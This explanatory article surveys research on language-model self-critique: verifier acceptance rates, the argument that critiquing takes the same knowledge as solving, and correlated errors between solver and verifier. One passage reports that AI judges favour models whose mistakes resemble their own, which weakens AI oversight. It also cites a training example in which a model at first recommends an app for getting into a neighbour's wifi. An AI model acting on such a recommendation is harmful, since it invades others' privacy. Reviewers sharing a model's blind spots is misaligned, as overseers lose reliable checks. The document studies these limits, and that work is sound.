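# Why language models fail to critique answers to problems they cannot solve

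## What self-critique is and how its success is measured

Self-critique is a large language model's review of an answer that the same model produced. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can use this ability to answer questions, write code and work through problems in words. Its first answer is often not its best, and is sometimes wrong. An easy and popular remedy is to ask the model to critique its answer and then to write an improved version. People prompt self-critique by hand when they ask a chatbot whether it is sure. Developers also build it into software, so that the review runs before anyone sees the answer.

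The usual self-critique loop has three steps. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback on it, then answers the original question again with the feedback in view. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate prompt for each step. Some researchers skip the written feedback and ask for a revised answer straight away. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles and word games, but keeps the explicit critique for harder reasoning and exam questions, where it is more likely to reveal a gap in the argument.

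Suppose someone asks a model in which year Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The right answer is 1964. The model writes 1962, and adds that the prize honoured her use of X-rays to work out the structures of molecules such as penicillin and vitamin B12. On review, the model goes over the answer piece by piece. Hodgkin was a chemist, she did use X-rays, the molecules are the right ones, and 1962 fits the period of her career. The critique reports no error and the revision repeats 1962. Every remark in that critique is true, yet none of them tests the year, because the model had nothing to compare 1962 with except its own earlier statement. (Max Perutz and John Kendrew won the chemistry prize in 1962, also for X-ray work on large molecules, so the slip is an easy one to make.)

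The exchange is invented, but it illustrates the problem. The model could not produce the answer 1964, and it is unclear whether it had any way to reject 1962.

### Four abilities under one name

"Critique" covers at least four abilities: judging that an answer is wrong, locating the error, explaining it, and repairing it. In the Hodgkin case, a reviewer who does all four would judge the answer wrong, point to the year and not the molecules, explain that the 1962 prize went to Perutz and Kendrew, and change the year to 1964. A reviewer can have some of these abilities without the rest. For example, someone who remembers who won in 1962 can reject the answer without knowing when Hodgkin won.

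The difference between judging an answer and locating its errors is easier to see in longer answers. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first faulty step in each. One puzzle asks for four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. The fourth step of the solution gives an order that omits "hypochlorite", but the fifth gives all four words, correctly sorted. The final answer is right despite the mistake in the reasoning, so a reviewer judging the answer should approve it, while a reviewer looking for errors should point to step four.

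Researchers have since built tests that isolate one ability at a time. Tyen and colleagues test whether a model can locate a mistake by asking for the exact number of the first faulty step, or a statement that there is none. A near miss counts as a failure. They test repair by telling the model where the mistake is. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defines detection, localisation and correction separately and uses a different prompt for each. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a test that removes most of the solving by showing the model a correct reference solution next to a faulty one and asking only where the faulty one goes wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, change the answer instead of the test. They have the model reason in discrete, complete steps so that a later review can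 refer to a specific step.

Li's scheme does not treat explanation separately, although an early study of self-critique centred on it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques that would help people check work too long or too difficult to check unaided. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the text is a story set in the video game Minecraft, the question asks for the setting, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom. The model has to state whether the summary contains a flaw, describe the flaw (the answer should mention that the setting is a video game), and then rewrite the summary. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all of these tasks together so that it could use what it learned from one in the others.

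Saunders and colleagues expected detecting a flaw and explaining it to differ in difficulty. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but still struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. A language model might likewise detect that an answer is poor without being able to say what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues sample two answers to the same question and use the model's yes-or-no judgement to choose between them. They then choose again using critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how valid and how serious each critique is, and the answer with the milder critique is chosen. If the model's judgement picks better answers than its critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that it does not articulate.

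A model can also write a fluent critique without having found an error, because a model required to write a critique will write one even when the answer is perfect. Saunders and colleagues built this requirement into their critique task and left the decision whether to criticise at all to a separate judgement.

### Review with and without outside help

Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model critiquing and revising its own answer without help from tools, documents, people, other models or an answer key. Many authors use "self-correction" more loosely. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a literature in which the term also covers systems that run code, search the web, consult a proof checker or receive feedback from a stronger model. Outside help changes the reviewer's task. If the model can look up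 a list of Nobel laureates, it can review the Hodgkin answer by comparing the answer's date with the listed one. Without the list, it has to recall the date from the same parameters that produced the answer.

Self-critique can receive outside help that is easy to overlook. A model may write all of its own critique while a program that holds the correct answers stops the review as soon as the model's answer is right. This keeps the model from revising a right answer into a wrong one, and Huang and colleagues traced several early reports of success to answer keys used in this way. Similarly, if the review prompt describes the task better than the first prompt did, the second answer may improve because of the clearer instructions rather than the critique. Kamoi and colleagues therefore insist that a fair test start from the best first answer the model can give.

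### Why people expected it to work

The main reason for optimism about self-critique was that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, while confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit takes a minute. Saunders and colleagues drew a comparison with computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, where many problems have solutions that are quick to verify but apparently slow to find. They also recognized the objection that a model that understood the flaws in its answer could perhaps have avoided them.

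Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used self-critique in training in *Constitutional AI*. They first prompt a model to say something harmful. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. They then give the model a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. When they tell it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea. The cycle can run several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short written list, and the final versions are used to train the next model.

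*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned the loop into a general method for improving answers without further training. The method is based on how people redraft, as when a writer softens an email that sounds curt or a programmer tidies code after getting it to work. A single language model writes the draft, the feedback and the revision. The prompts contain worked examples of good feedback, which names a particular phrase or line and proposes a concrete change, and each round includes the earlier drafts and comments. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the model's own feedback indicates that nothing more needs fixing. In the second case, only the model has approved the answer, so any error it missed remains.

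*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, describes agents, which are models that act over many steps. They try a task, learn whether they failed, write a short reflection on what went wrong and keep it in memory for the next attempt. The model writes the reflection, but the signal that it failed often comes from outside the model. In a text game about household chores, the signal comes either from a language model's judgement or from a hand-written rule that marks an attempt as failed when the agent keeps repeating an action to no effect or takes more than thirty actions. In programming, it comes from tests that the model writes for its own code. On factual questions, it comes from a comparison with the correct answer. Reflexion is therefore only partly intrinsic, and least so on factual questions like the one about Hodgkin's year.

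These methods are all called critique, but they involve quite different tasks. A reader can largely tell from the text and the stated standard whether an email is curt or whether a reply helps someone break into a network. Checking the year a prize was awarded requires information from outside the text, so success at softening emails is weak evidence that a model can catch a wrong date.

### Counting what the critic did

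A model is the solver when it produces an answer and the verifier when it judges an answer right or wrong. Two rates measure the verifier's performance. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call these the true positive rate and false positive rate, and combine the verifier's verdicts with the solver's accuracy into a measure of the verifier's usefulness, verifier gain. A perfect verifier has a T of 100% and an F of zero. A verifier that approves everything has 100% for both, so its approval carries no information.

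Revision then has four possible outcomes: a wrong answer becomes right, a right answer becomes wrong, a right answer stays right, or a wrong answer stays wrong. The table shows the results for 100 hypothetical questions in a loop where the model revises only the answers it has rejected.

| First answer | Number | Accepted | Rejected | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
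| Right | 60 | 54 | 6 | 56 | 4 |
| Wrong | 40 | 30 | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 16 | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy is 60% both before and after the review because the critic corrected four wrong answers and ruined four correct ones. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the critic changed anything. The critic approved 54 of the 60 correct answers, so T is 90%, and 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so F is 75%.

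The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, here 4 out of 40, or 10%. The loss rate, k, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong, here 4 out of 60, or about 7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, show how such rates determine the result. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − k) + (1 − *a*)c.

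The first term counts the right answers that revision preserves, and the second counts the wrong answers it repairs. With the numbers in the table, the sum is 56% plus 4%, or 60%. Revision raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)c exceeds *a*k. A solver that starts at 60% accuracy therefore needs a correction rate more than one and a half times its loss rate. At 95%, there are nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so the correction rate has to be more than nineteen times the loss rate.

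The four outcomes don't show whether the verifier detected an error. Of the 36 answers in the table that were wrong at both the start and the end, the verifier had approved 30, which are failures of detection. It had rejected the other six, but the model replaced them with different wrong answers, as if it had changed 1962 to 1963, so those are failures of repair. A count of final answers therefore has to be reported together with T and F. In loops that ask for a new attempt whatever the verdict, the model may also reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without having detected any error in the old answer.

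The share of correct verdicts can also mislead, because it depends on how many wrong answers the test contains. Four of the five puzzle sets that Tyen and colleagues assembled each contain 300 solutions, of which 255 end in a wrong answer. A verifier that rejected all 300 would be right 85% of the time but have a T of zero.

For these reasons, Kamoi and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate the feedback itself as well as the revised answers. This includes checking the feedback's content, because a verifier can reach a correct verdict for a false reason. If a verifier rejects the answer 1962 and gives as its reason that Hodgkin never won the prize, the verdict is correct, but the critique would mislead anyone who acted on it.

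## The argument that a model cannot critique what it cannot solve

Huang and colleagues began their study with a puzzle: if a model can correct its own answer, why did it not give the right answer the first time? Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked much the same about models that grade other models' work. They compared such a grader to a student who could not answer an exam question and now has to mark the exam without an answer key. Written out as an argument, the suspicion behind both questions has three premises and a conclusion:

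1. A useful critique must separate right answers from wrong ones.
2. For some problems, separating them takes the same knowledge as answering.
3. A second pass by the same model adds no new knowledge.
4. So when a model cannot answer one of these problems because it lacks the knowledge, its critique cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) link checking to answering (premise 2) in *Critic-CoT*, where they write that solving and self-critique both depend on a model's inherent knowledge. They trained Llama 3 70B to criticise and repair solutions step by step, and the accuracy of its first answers on a set of competition maths problems also rose, from 50.4% to 57.6%. That fits the premise, but the stronger GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the training critiques, so Llama may also have learned some mathematics from it. Huang and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation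 for the claim that a second pass adds nothing (premise 3). A well-designed first prompt should already draw out the model's best answer, and on reasoning tasks a request to review that answer contains no further help with the question.

Krumdick and colleagues tested the exam analogy. They collected 1,200 answers to questions in maths, reasoning and finance, had people mark them, and compared those marks with five models' marks. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 and 0.21. The models graded much worse when they could not answer the question themselves, though still somewhat better than chance.

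### When a verdict carries no information

The true and false acceptance rates, T and F, give "separate" an exact meaning. Suppose a solver answers a share *a* of questions correctly. The verifier accepts a share T of those right answers, which is *a*T of all answers, and a share F of the wrong ones, which is (1 − *a*)F of all answers. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore *a*T divided by *a*T + (1 − *a*)F. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as this accuracy minus the solver's original accuracy:

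gain = *a*T / (*a*T + (1 − *a*)F) − *a*.

Putting both terms over the same denominator gives

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(T − F) / (*a*T + (1 − *a*)F).

If the solver gets some questions right and some wrong, and the verifier accepts at least some answers, every factor in this expression except T − F is positive. So the gain is zero exactly when T = F, and negative when the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

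Suppose a solver gets 30 of 100 questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers (T) and 90% of the wrong ones (F). It accepts 27 right answers and 63 wrong ones, so 30% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before any checking. If F falls to 60% and T stays at 90%, the verifier accepts 27 right answers and 42 wrong ones. About 39% of the accepted answers are then right, which is an improvement, but most are still wrong.

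In practice, some verifiers do fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), pairs of models worked through 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. When Anthropic's Haiku reviewed answers from the larger Sonnet model, 32.1% of the wrong first answers went through unchanged, compared with 25.0% of the right ones. The difference could be noise. One explanation the paper considers is that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A pair of GPT and Gemini models did far better on the same questions, where 73.5% of right answers and 36.9% of wrong ones went through.

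On a question that the solver never gets right, *a* is zero, so the formula gives a gain of zero however good the verifier is, because there are no right answers to select. But a verifier that rejects the wrong answers is still useful, since the model can then admit that it does not know. The formula doesn't count this benefit, so F is worth reporting by itself on the hardest questions.

Averages can also hide the failure. A solver might get 80 of 100 easy questions right but only 10 of 100 hard ones. Suppose T is 95% and F is 20% on the easy questions, while both are 90% on the hard ones. Across all 200, T is 94%, F is 77%, and filtering raises accuracy from 45% to 50%. The critic looks mildly useful, but on the hard questions only 10% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before filtering. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) documents a related error on GPQA, a set of graduate-level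 science questions. Forecasts from pooled acceptance rates overstated the benefit of checking about twofold because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

### Four meanings of "cannot solve"

A wrong answer does not show why the model failed. The model may lack a necessary fact or method, or hold a misconception. It may also have everything it needs but have made a slip or searched poorly for a solution. The argument that a model cannot critique what it cannot solve is strong except in these last two cases.

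The argument is simplest when the model lacks a fact. If a model has not learned that Dorothy Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize in 1964, it has no basis for preferring 1964 to 1962 and should accept the two dates about equally often. This holds only for plausible errors. The same model could still reject 1864 because it has learned roughly when she lived.

It is less clear how often a model lacks the fact it needs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly in answer to ordinary questions. So when a frontier model fails to recall an encyclopedia fact, it has usually still learned that fact, though it won't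 have learned what is in a company's private files or last night's news.

When an answer is missing a method, a reviewer may notice a weak point without being able to tell how much it matters. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of models that writes and criticises proofs for open mathematical problems. One of its proofs relied on a technical assertion that the cited references did not establish. The system's critic accepted the proof, but human referees rejected it. GPT-5.5-Pro, shown only the proof, partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After being shown a human solution, it asked for major revisions, because the solution made clear how substantial the missing component was.

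Weaker reviewers may not even find the weak point in the reasoning. In one example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the solver answered 6 to a maths problem whose correct answer is 133. The weakest reviewer restated the solver's reasoning step by step in more polished language and declared it correct. The example was chosen for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

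A model with a firm misconception critiques worse than one that simply doesn't know the answer. If it has learned that Hodgkin won in 1962 and relies on that belief when reviewing answers, it will confirm 1962 and reject 1964, so F can exceed T. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors of this sort by asking each question fifteen more times. It called an error self-consistent if every repetition gave the same wrong answer. The paper also had the model judge whether its answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a right answer outscored a wrong one 76% of the time when the wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 63% of the time when they were self-consistent. For Qwen2.5 14B the figures were 67% and 53%, where 50% would be guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but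 about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

Repeating a wrong answer suggests a misconception but does not prove one, since a model that is guessing may also give the same answer each time. In both cases, asking again does not expose the error.

A model that makes a slip or fails to find the answer may still have the knowledge it needs. It has dropped a minus sign, tried the wrong approach first, or failed to recall a name it has learned. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives models only the first token of the right answer, a word or part of one, and identifies a class of factual errors that this cue corrects. The cue reveals part of the answer, but the model has to supply the rest. The argument is about models that lack the knowledge, so it doesn't explain why a model would miss these errors when reviewing an answer.

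Having the knowledge to solve a problem makes a good critique possible but does not guarantee one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini, given several attempts at each problem in a set, reached a correct solution on 54.7% of them but picked out a correct one on only 41.9%. On the other 12.8%, the model had solved the problem at least once but could not tell which attempt had worked.

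### Objections to the premises

A critique that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones could still be useful by making the model try again. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) reports visual puzzles that models failed at first but solved after rounds of critique, though the sample is tiny. The improvement may come from the new attempts rather than the critique. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) gave GPT-4 puzzles and planning tasks and used a reliable external checker to decide when it had finished. Just asking it to try again kept most of the benefit of more elaborate feedback. Overturning the premise would require a critic with T equal to F whose comments still helped the solver more than the same number of fresh attempts.

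**Some answers are easy to check.** Confirming a filled-in sudoku takes only the rules, so checking does not always take the same knowledge as answering. The premise still holds because it covers only some problems, such as those where the answer is just a date and there are no rules to check it against.

Stechly and colleagues doubt that the comparison with complexity theory applies to language models, because the theory counts the steps of an algorithm. If a model instead retrieves text that resembles what it has read, the number of steps is irrelevant, and checking may be no easier than solving. This objection holds only to the extent that models work by retrieval. A model that goes through a sudoku row by row is carrying out a procedure, even if it learned the procedure from text, so logic puzzles of this kind allow a direct test of the comparison.

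Giving useful feedback on an unfinished answer can be hard even when checking a finished one is easy. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this for circuit satisfiability, the problem of finding on-off inputs that switch on the output of a logic circuit. Checking a complete set of inputs takes one run of the circuit. But when only half the inputs are set, a critic can tell whether the solver is still on track only by working out whether any choice of the remaining inputs would succeed, which is as hard as the original problem. So a model may be able to reject its final answer without being able to tell which step to change.

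Models can sometimes recognise an answer they could not produce, as people often do with names. Calderon and colleagues found this pattern for some multiple-choice questions. But such recognition is evidence that the model had learned the fact and originally failed to retrieve it, and the argument does not cover errors of that kind. A model reviewing an answer also has less to recognise than one answering a multiple-choice question, because the text under review may not contain the right answer.

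**A contradiction can expose an error to someone who does not know the answer.** A reader who does not know when a battle took place can reject an account that puts it both before and after the king's death. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies this idea by requiring every critique to include a witness, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction, that a verifier can check without solving the problem. This is probably the best way for a critic to work honestly without knowing the answer, but it catches only errors that such a witness can demonstrate. For example, the wrong date in "Hodgkin won in 1962" contradicts nothing else in the answer about her.

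A model can look for contradictions between several of its answers as well as within one. Tan and colleagues tested a method that scores an answer by how much repeated samples disagree in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 88% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the model repeated the same error. The method treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right, so it gave these repeated errors good scores.

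Premise 2 is about only some problems, so even a hundred easily checked puzzles would not refute it. Bare facts would be a fairer test. One could take facts that a model fails to supply even after reading the passage that leads up to them, pair each right answer with an equally plausible wrong one, and ask the model whether each answer is correct. If it reliably accepted more of the right answers than the wrong ones, then checking those facts would not require the knowledge needed to supply them.

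**A second pass adds computation but no new facts.** Someone who adds up a column of figures twice catches mistakes without learning anything new about arithmetic. Calderon and colleagues measured a similar effect by letting models reason at length before answering. In models trained for such reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded.

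The size of that difference supports premise 3, since extra computation is much better at finding stored facts than at replacing absent ones. If it recovered both about equally often, the premise would be false. The 5–20% does call for more careful wording. A model can sometimes infer a fact from others it has learned, or make an educated guess, and the test may have missed some facts that were stored all along. A second pass can therefore produce new conclusions, but it brings in no new information about the world.

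Models can also do the computation before they are asked for a critique, and in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues they did it before answering. Lu and colleagues searched models' first answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate round of self-verification added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already done most of the checking they could do. So when a critique adds nothing, it does not always mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

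Knowledge comes in degrees, which is a problem for the argument's conclusion more than for any of its premises. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping one software library for another, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers, both with and without simulated user feedback about the problem. They then showed Gemini pairs of revisions by a smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed the feedback.

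The lower figure is far from chance. It probably overstates how well a model can review its own answer, because choosing between two versions may well be easier than judging one, and Gemini did not write the text. Even so, "cannot separate" is too strong as a general conclusion. Missing knowledge reduces the distance between T and F, and eliminates it only when the model has no relevant information.

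Mathematical proofs don't settle whether a model can critique what it cannot solve, either. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that a model cannot measure its own calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its actual accuracy, without labelled answers. But calibration error is different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the same paper finds that confidence does carry information about which answers are right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* is more relevant. It shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best statistical correction of its verdicts can save at most half of the human-labelled answers that the evaluation would otherwise need. This limits how useful such a judge is for measuring a model's overall accuracy, but leaves open whether it can catch a particular mistake.

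### When solver and verifier share failure modes

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument that does not depend on ignorance. A model that reviews its own work has the same training data and tendencies as when it solved the problem, and often the same conversation in its context. It is therefore likely to err as a verifier on the questions where it erred as a solver, which makes the acceptance rate F high for the wrong answers it produces. If it accepts 99% of them, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, even with T at 100%.

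Asking for more reviews helps only if their mistakes differ. *Odds Law* (2026) works out the most favourable case, in which verdicts are independent once we know whether the answer is right. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by T/F. For the solver that is right 30% of the time and the verifier with T at 90% and F at 60%, one acceptance raises the chance of a right answer to 39%, three raise it to 59%, and ten to 96%. If T equals F, the multiplier is 1, and more reviews don't change the odds.

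At the other extreme, every review repeats the first verdict, and ten acceptances leave the chance at 39%. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* proves a general bound for such cases. If the reviews are linked to the truth only through the answer itself and a blind spot they all share, then any number of them carries no more information about correctness than the blind spot does. A system that treats the reviews as independent will still grow more confident. The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the reviews have no other link to the truth, and the proof doesn't show how closely a real model satisfies it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the cases in between and concludes that F has to be measured on the solver's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones its solver tends to make.

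A model that merely lacks a fact should accept a plausible wrong answer whoever wrote it, whereas a model whose critiques share the failure modes of its answers should accept its own wrong answers more often. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a new conversation with the author hidden. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each error was. Because the author was hidden, the models are unlikely to have been favouring answers they knew to be their own. A simpler explanation is that a model produces the wrong answers it finds convincing, as a person with a misconception does.

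In other cases the model has the knowledge but does not use it. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* cites experiments by Tsui in which 14 models could correct an error in someone else's solution, but failed to correct the same error in their own output 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" and a remark that there might be an error cut this failure rate by 89.3%. These additions gave the models no new information about the problem, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct those errors.

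Starting a fresh conversation is an easy remedy for failures of this second kind. In the *ProofCouncil* system, a critic that had seen the earlier discussion accepted intermediate versions of an incomplete proof seven times, while a critic without that history rejected every version. However, a fresh conversation cannot supply a fact the model lacks, and in *Verification Mirage* models still preferred their own errors after starting afresh.

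Using a different model as the reviewer helps more, provided that it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. However, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make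 it harder to find an independent reviewer for the strongest models.

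## Whether checking ability follows solving ability

If checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, models that solve more problems should also judge answers better, and each model should judge worst on the problems it cannot solve. Both predictions hold on average, but how closely checking ability follows solving ability depends on the type and difficulty of the problem and on whether the model is judging its own answers.

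### What makes an answer quick to check

Verifying a completed sudoku grid takes 27 short checks, one for each row, column and box, however hard the puzzle was. Solving the puzzle can take far more work, because the solver may have to try a digit, follow its consequences and backtrack if it leads to a contradiction.

Satisfiability problems can also be much harder to solve than to check. They ask for a way to set variables to true or false that makes a whole logical formula true. In 3SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "a, or b, or not c", and every clause needs at least one true term. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and every known method for finding one that works can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. Checking a given assignment takes only one pass through the list to confirm that each clause contains a true term.

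The obvious way to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) is to multiply them again. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If the row is 0, 1, 1, 4 and the column is 1, 1, 3, 2, the entry is 0×1 + 1×1 + 1×3 + 4×2 = 12. A shortcut does exist, although Lu and colleagues, who tested models on all three tasks, write that there is none like the one for sudoku. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s multiplies the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies the same column by the second original matrix and then the first, and compares the results. If the product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, and repeating the test makes a miss very unlikely. The test saves a lot of work on large matrices, but Lu and colleagues used 4-by-4 matrices, for which two rounds take nearly as much arithmetic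 as multiplying again.

Someone who doubts an entry in a matrix can recompute it from the numbers on the page, and may avoid the original mistake. There is no such procedure for checking a specialist fact like the date of Dorothy Hodgkin's Nobel Prize.

Lu and colleagues found a similar division in models' results. They used sudoku, 3SAT, matrix products, school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (AIME), and four sets of questions on common sense, social science and natural science. On sudoku, 3SAT and the two maths sets, verifiers were more accurate relative to how often models solved the problems, and keeping only the answers they accepted raised accuracy more. Checking helped less on the common-sense and specialist questions because, they say, verifying such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

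The results fit that explanation, but complexity theory cannot account for all of them. A numerical answer to a competition problem usually has no quick test, yet competition maths showed the same pattern as sudoku. One possible reason is that a maths question states all its details, so a verifier with the right methods can work through it again. Lu and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen similar competition problems in training. The puzzles were so small that they hardly test the theory, which describes how the work grows as problems get larger. The sudoku grids had only twelve empty cells, and the formulas had at most eight variables, so there were at most 256 assignments to try. In the paper's 3SAT example, every clause contains the variable d, so setting d to true solves the whole problem.

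Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had already contrasted puzzles with facts. They measured the generation-verification gap by having a model write 128 answers to each question and score each one. They then kept the answers with the best scores and compared their accuracy with that of the full set. If the scores are at all related to correctness, the kept answers should be more accurate. Most models gained nothing on information retrieval, or on reasoning problems beyond their ability. Lu and colleagues summarise the contrast by saying that models could improve their own answers on sudoku but not on factual recall. *Mind the Gap* used only base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the gap for facts alone.

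In a less controlled test of specialist knowledge, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a language model did the grading, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Poor answers and poor grading occurred together, but the study did not test whether one caused the other.

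### Better solvers are usually better verifiers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Their main comparison covers the 21 that had further training after the base stage. The prompt told each verifier it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer and asked it to reason before giving a verdict. Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. Within each family, larger models rejected fewer right answers. But the false acceptance rate, F, did not fall reliably with size, and often rose.

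The link between solving and checking also changes with difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and verify answers to them. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of attempts that succeeded, with 64 attempts per model. They scored verifiers by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

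On problems of medium difficulty, checking ability rose almost linearly with solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, more solving ability made little difference to checking. On maths problems that the models together solved in 20–30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as verifiers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable checking requires more solving ability than even the best models in the study had on such problems.

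Solving ability also failed to predict checking ability on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, yet their scores as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem could in principle check an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. Apparently, the weaker verifiers either did not always do this or were swayed by the argument they were checking.

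A model's general quality is an even poorer guide to its checking ability than its solving ability is. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a research centre in Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then had models judge whether the feedback was valid. Most judges accepted nearly all of it. A high Elo rating, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, did not predict whether a model would catch bad feedback.

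Averages like these compare one model with another. Krumdick and colleagues found that a single model also judges worse on the questions it got wrong, when it grades one answer at a time. Finance professionals wrote 160 of their questions, spending about an hour on each, and another 40 came from an existing set of maths and reasoning problems. In another version of the test, the judge chose between a right answer and a wrong one. It saw every pair in both orders, and a changed choice counted as a tie.

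On the same scale of agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. Microsoft's Phi 4 fell from 0.67 to −0.08, no better than guessing. Most of GPT-4o's drop came from lacking the right answer, rather than from the questions being harder to grade. When Krumdick and colleagues gave it an expert's answer to compare with, it scored 0.92 on the first group and 0.83 on the second.

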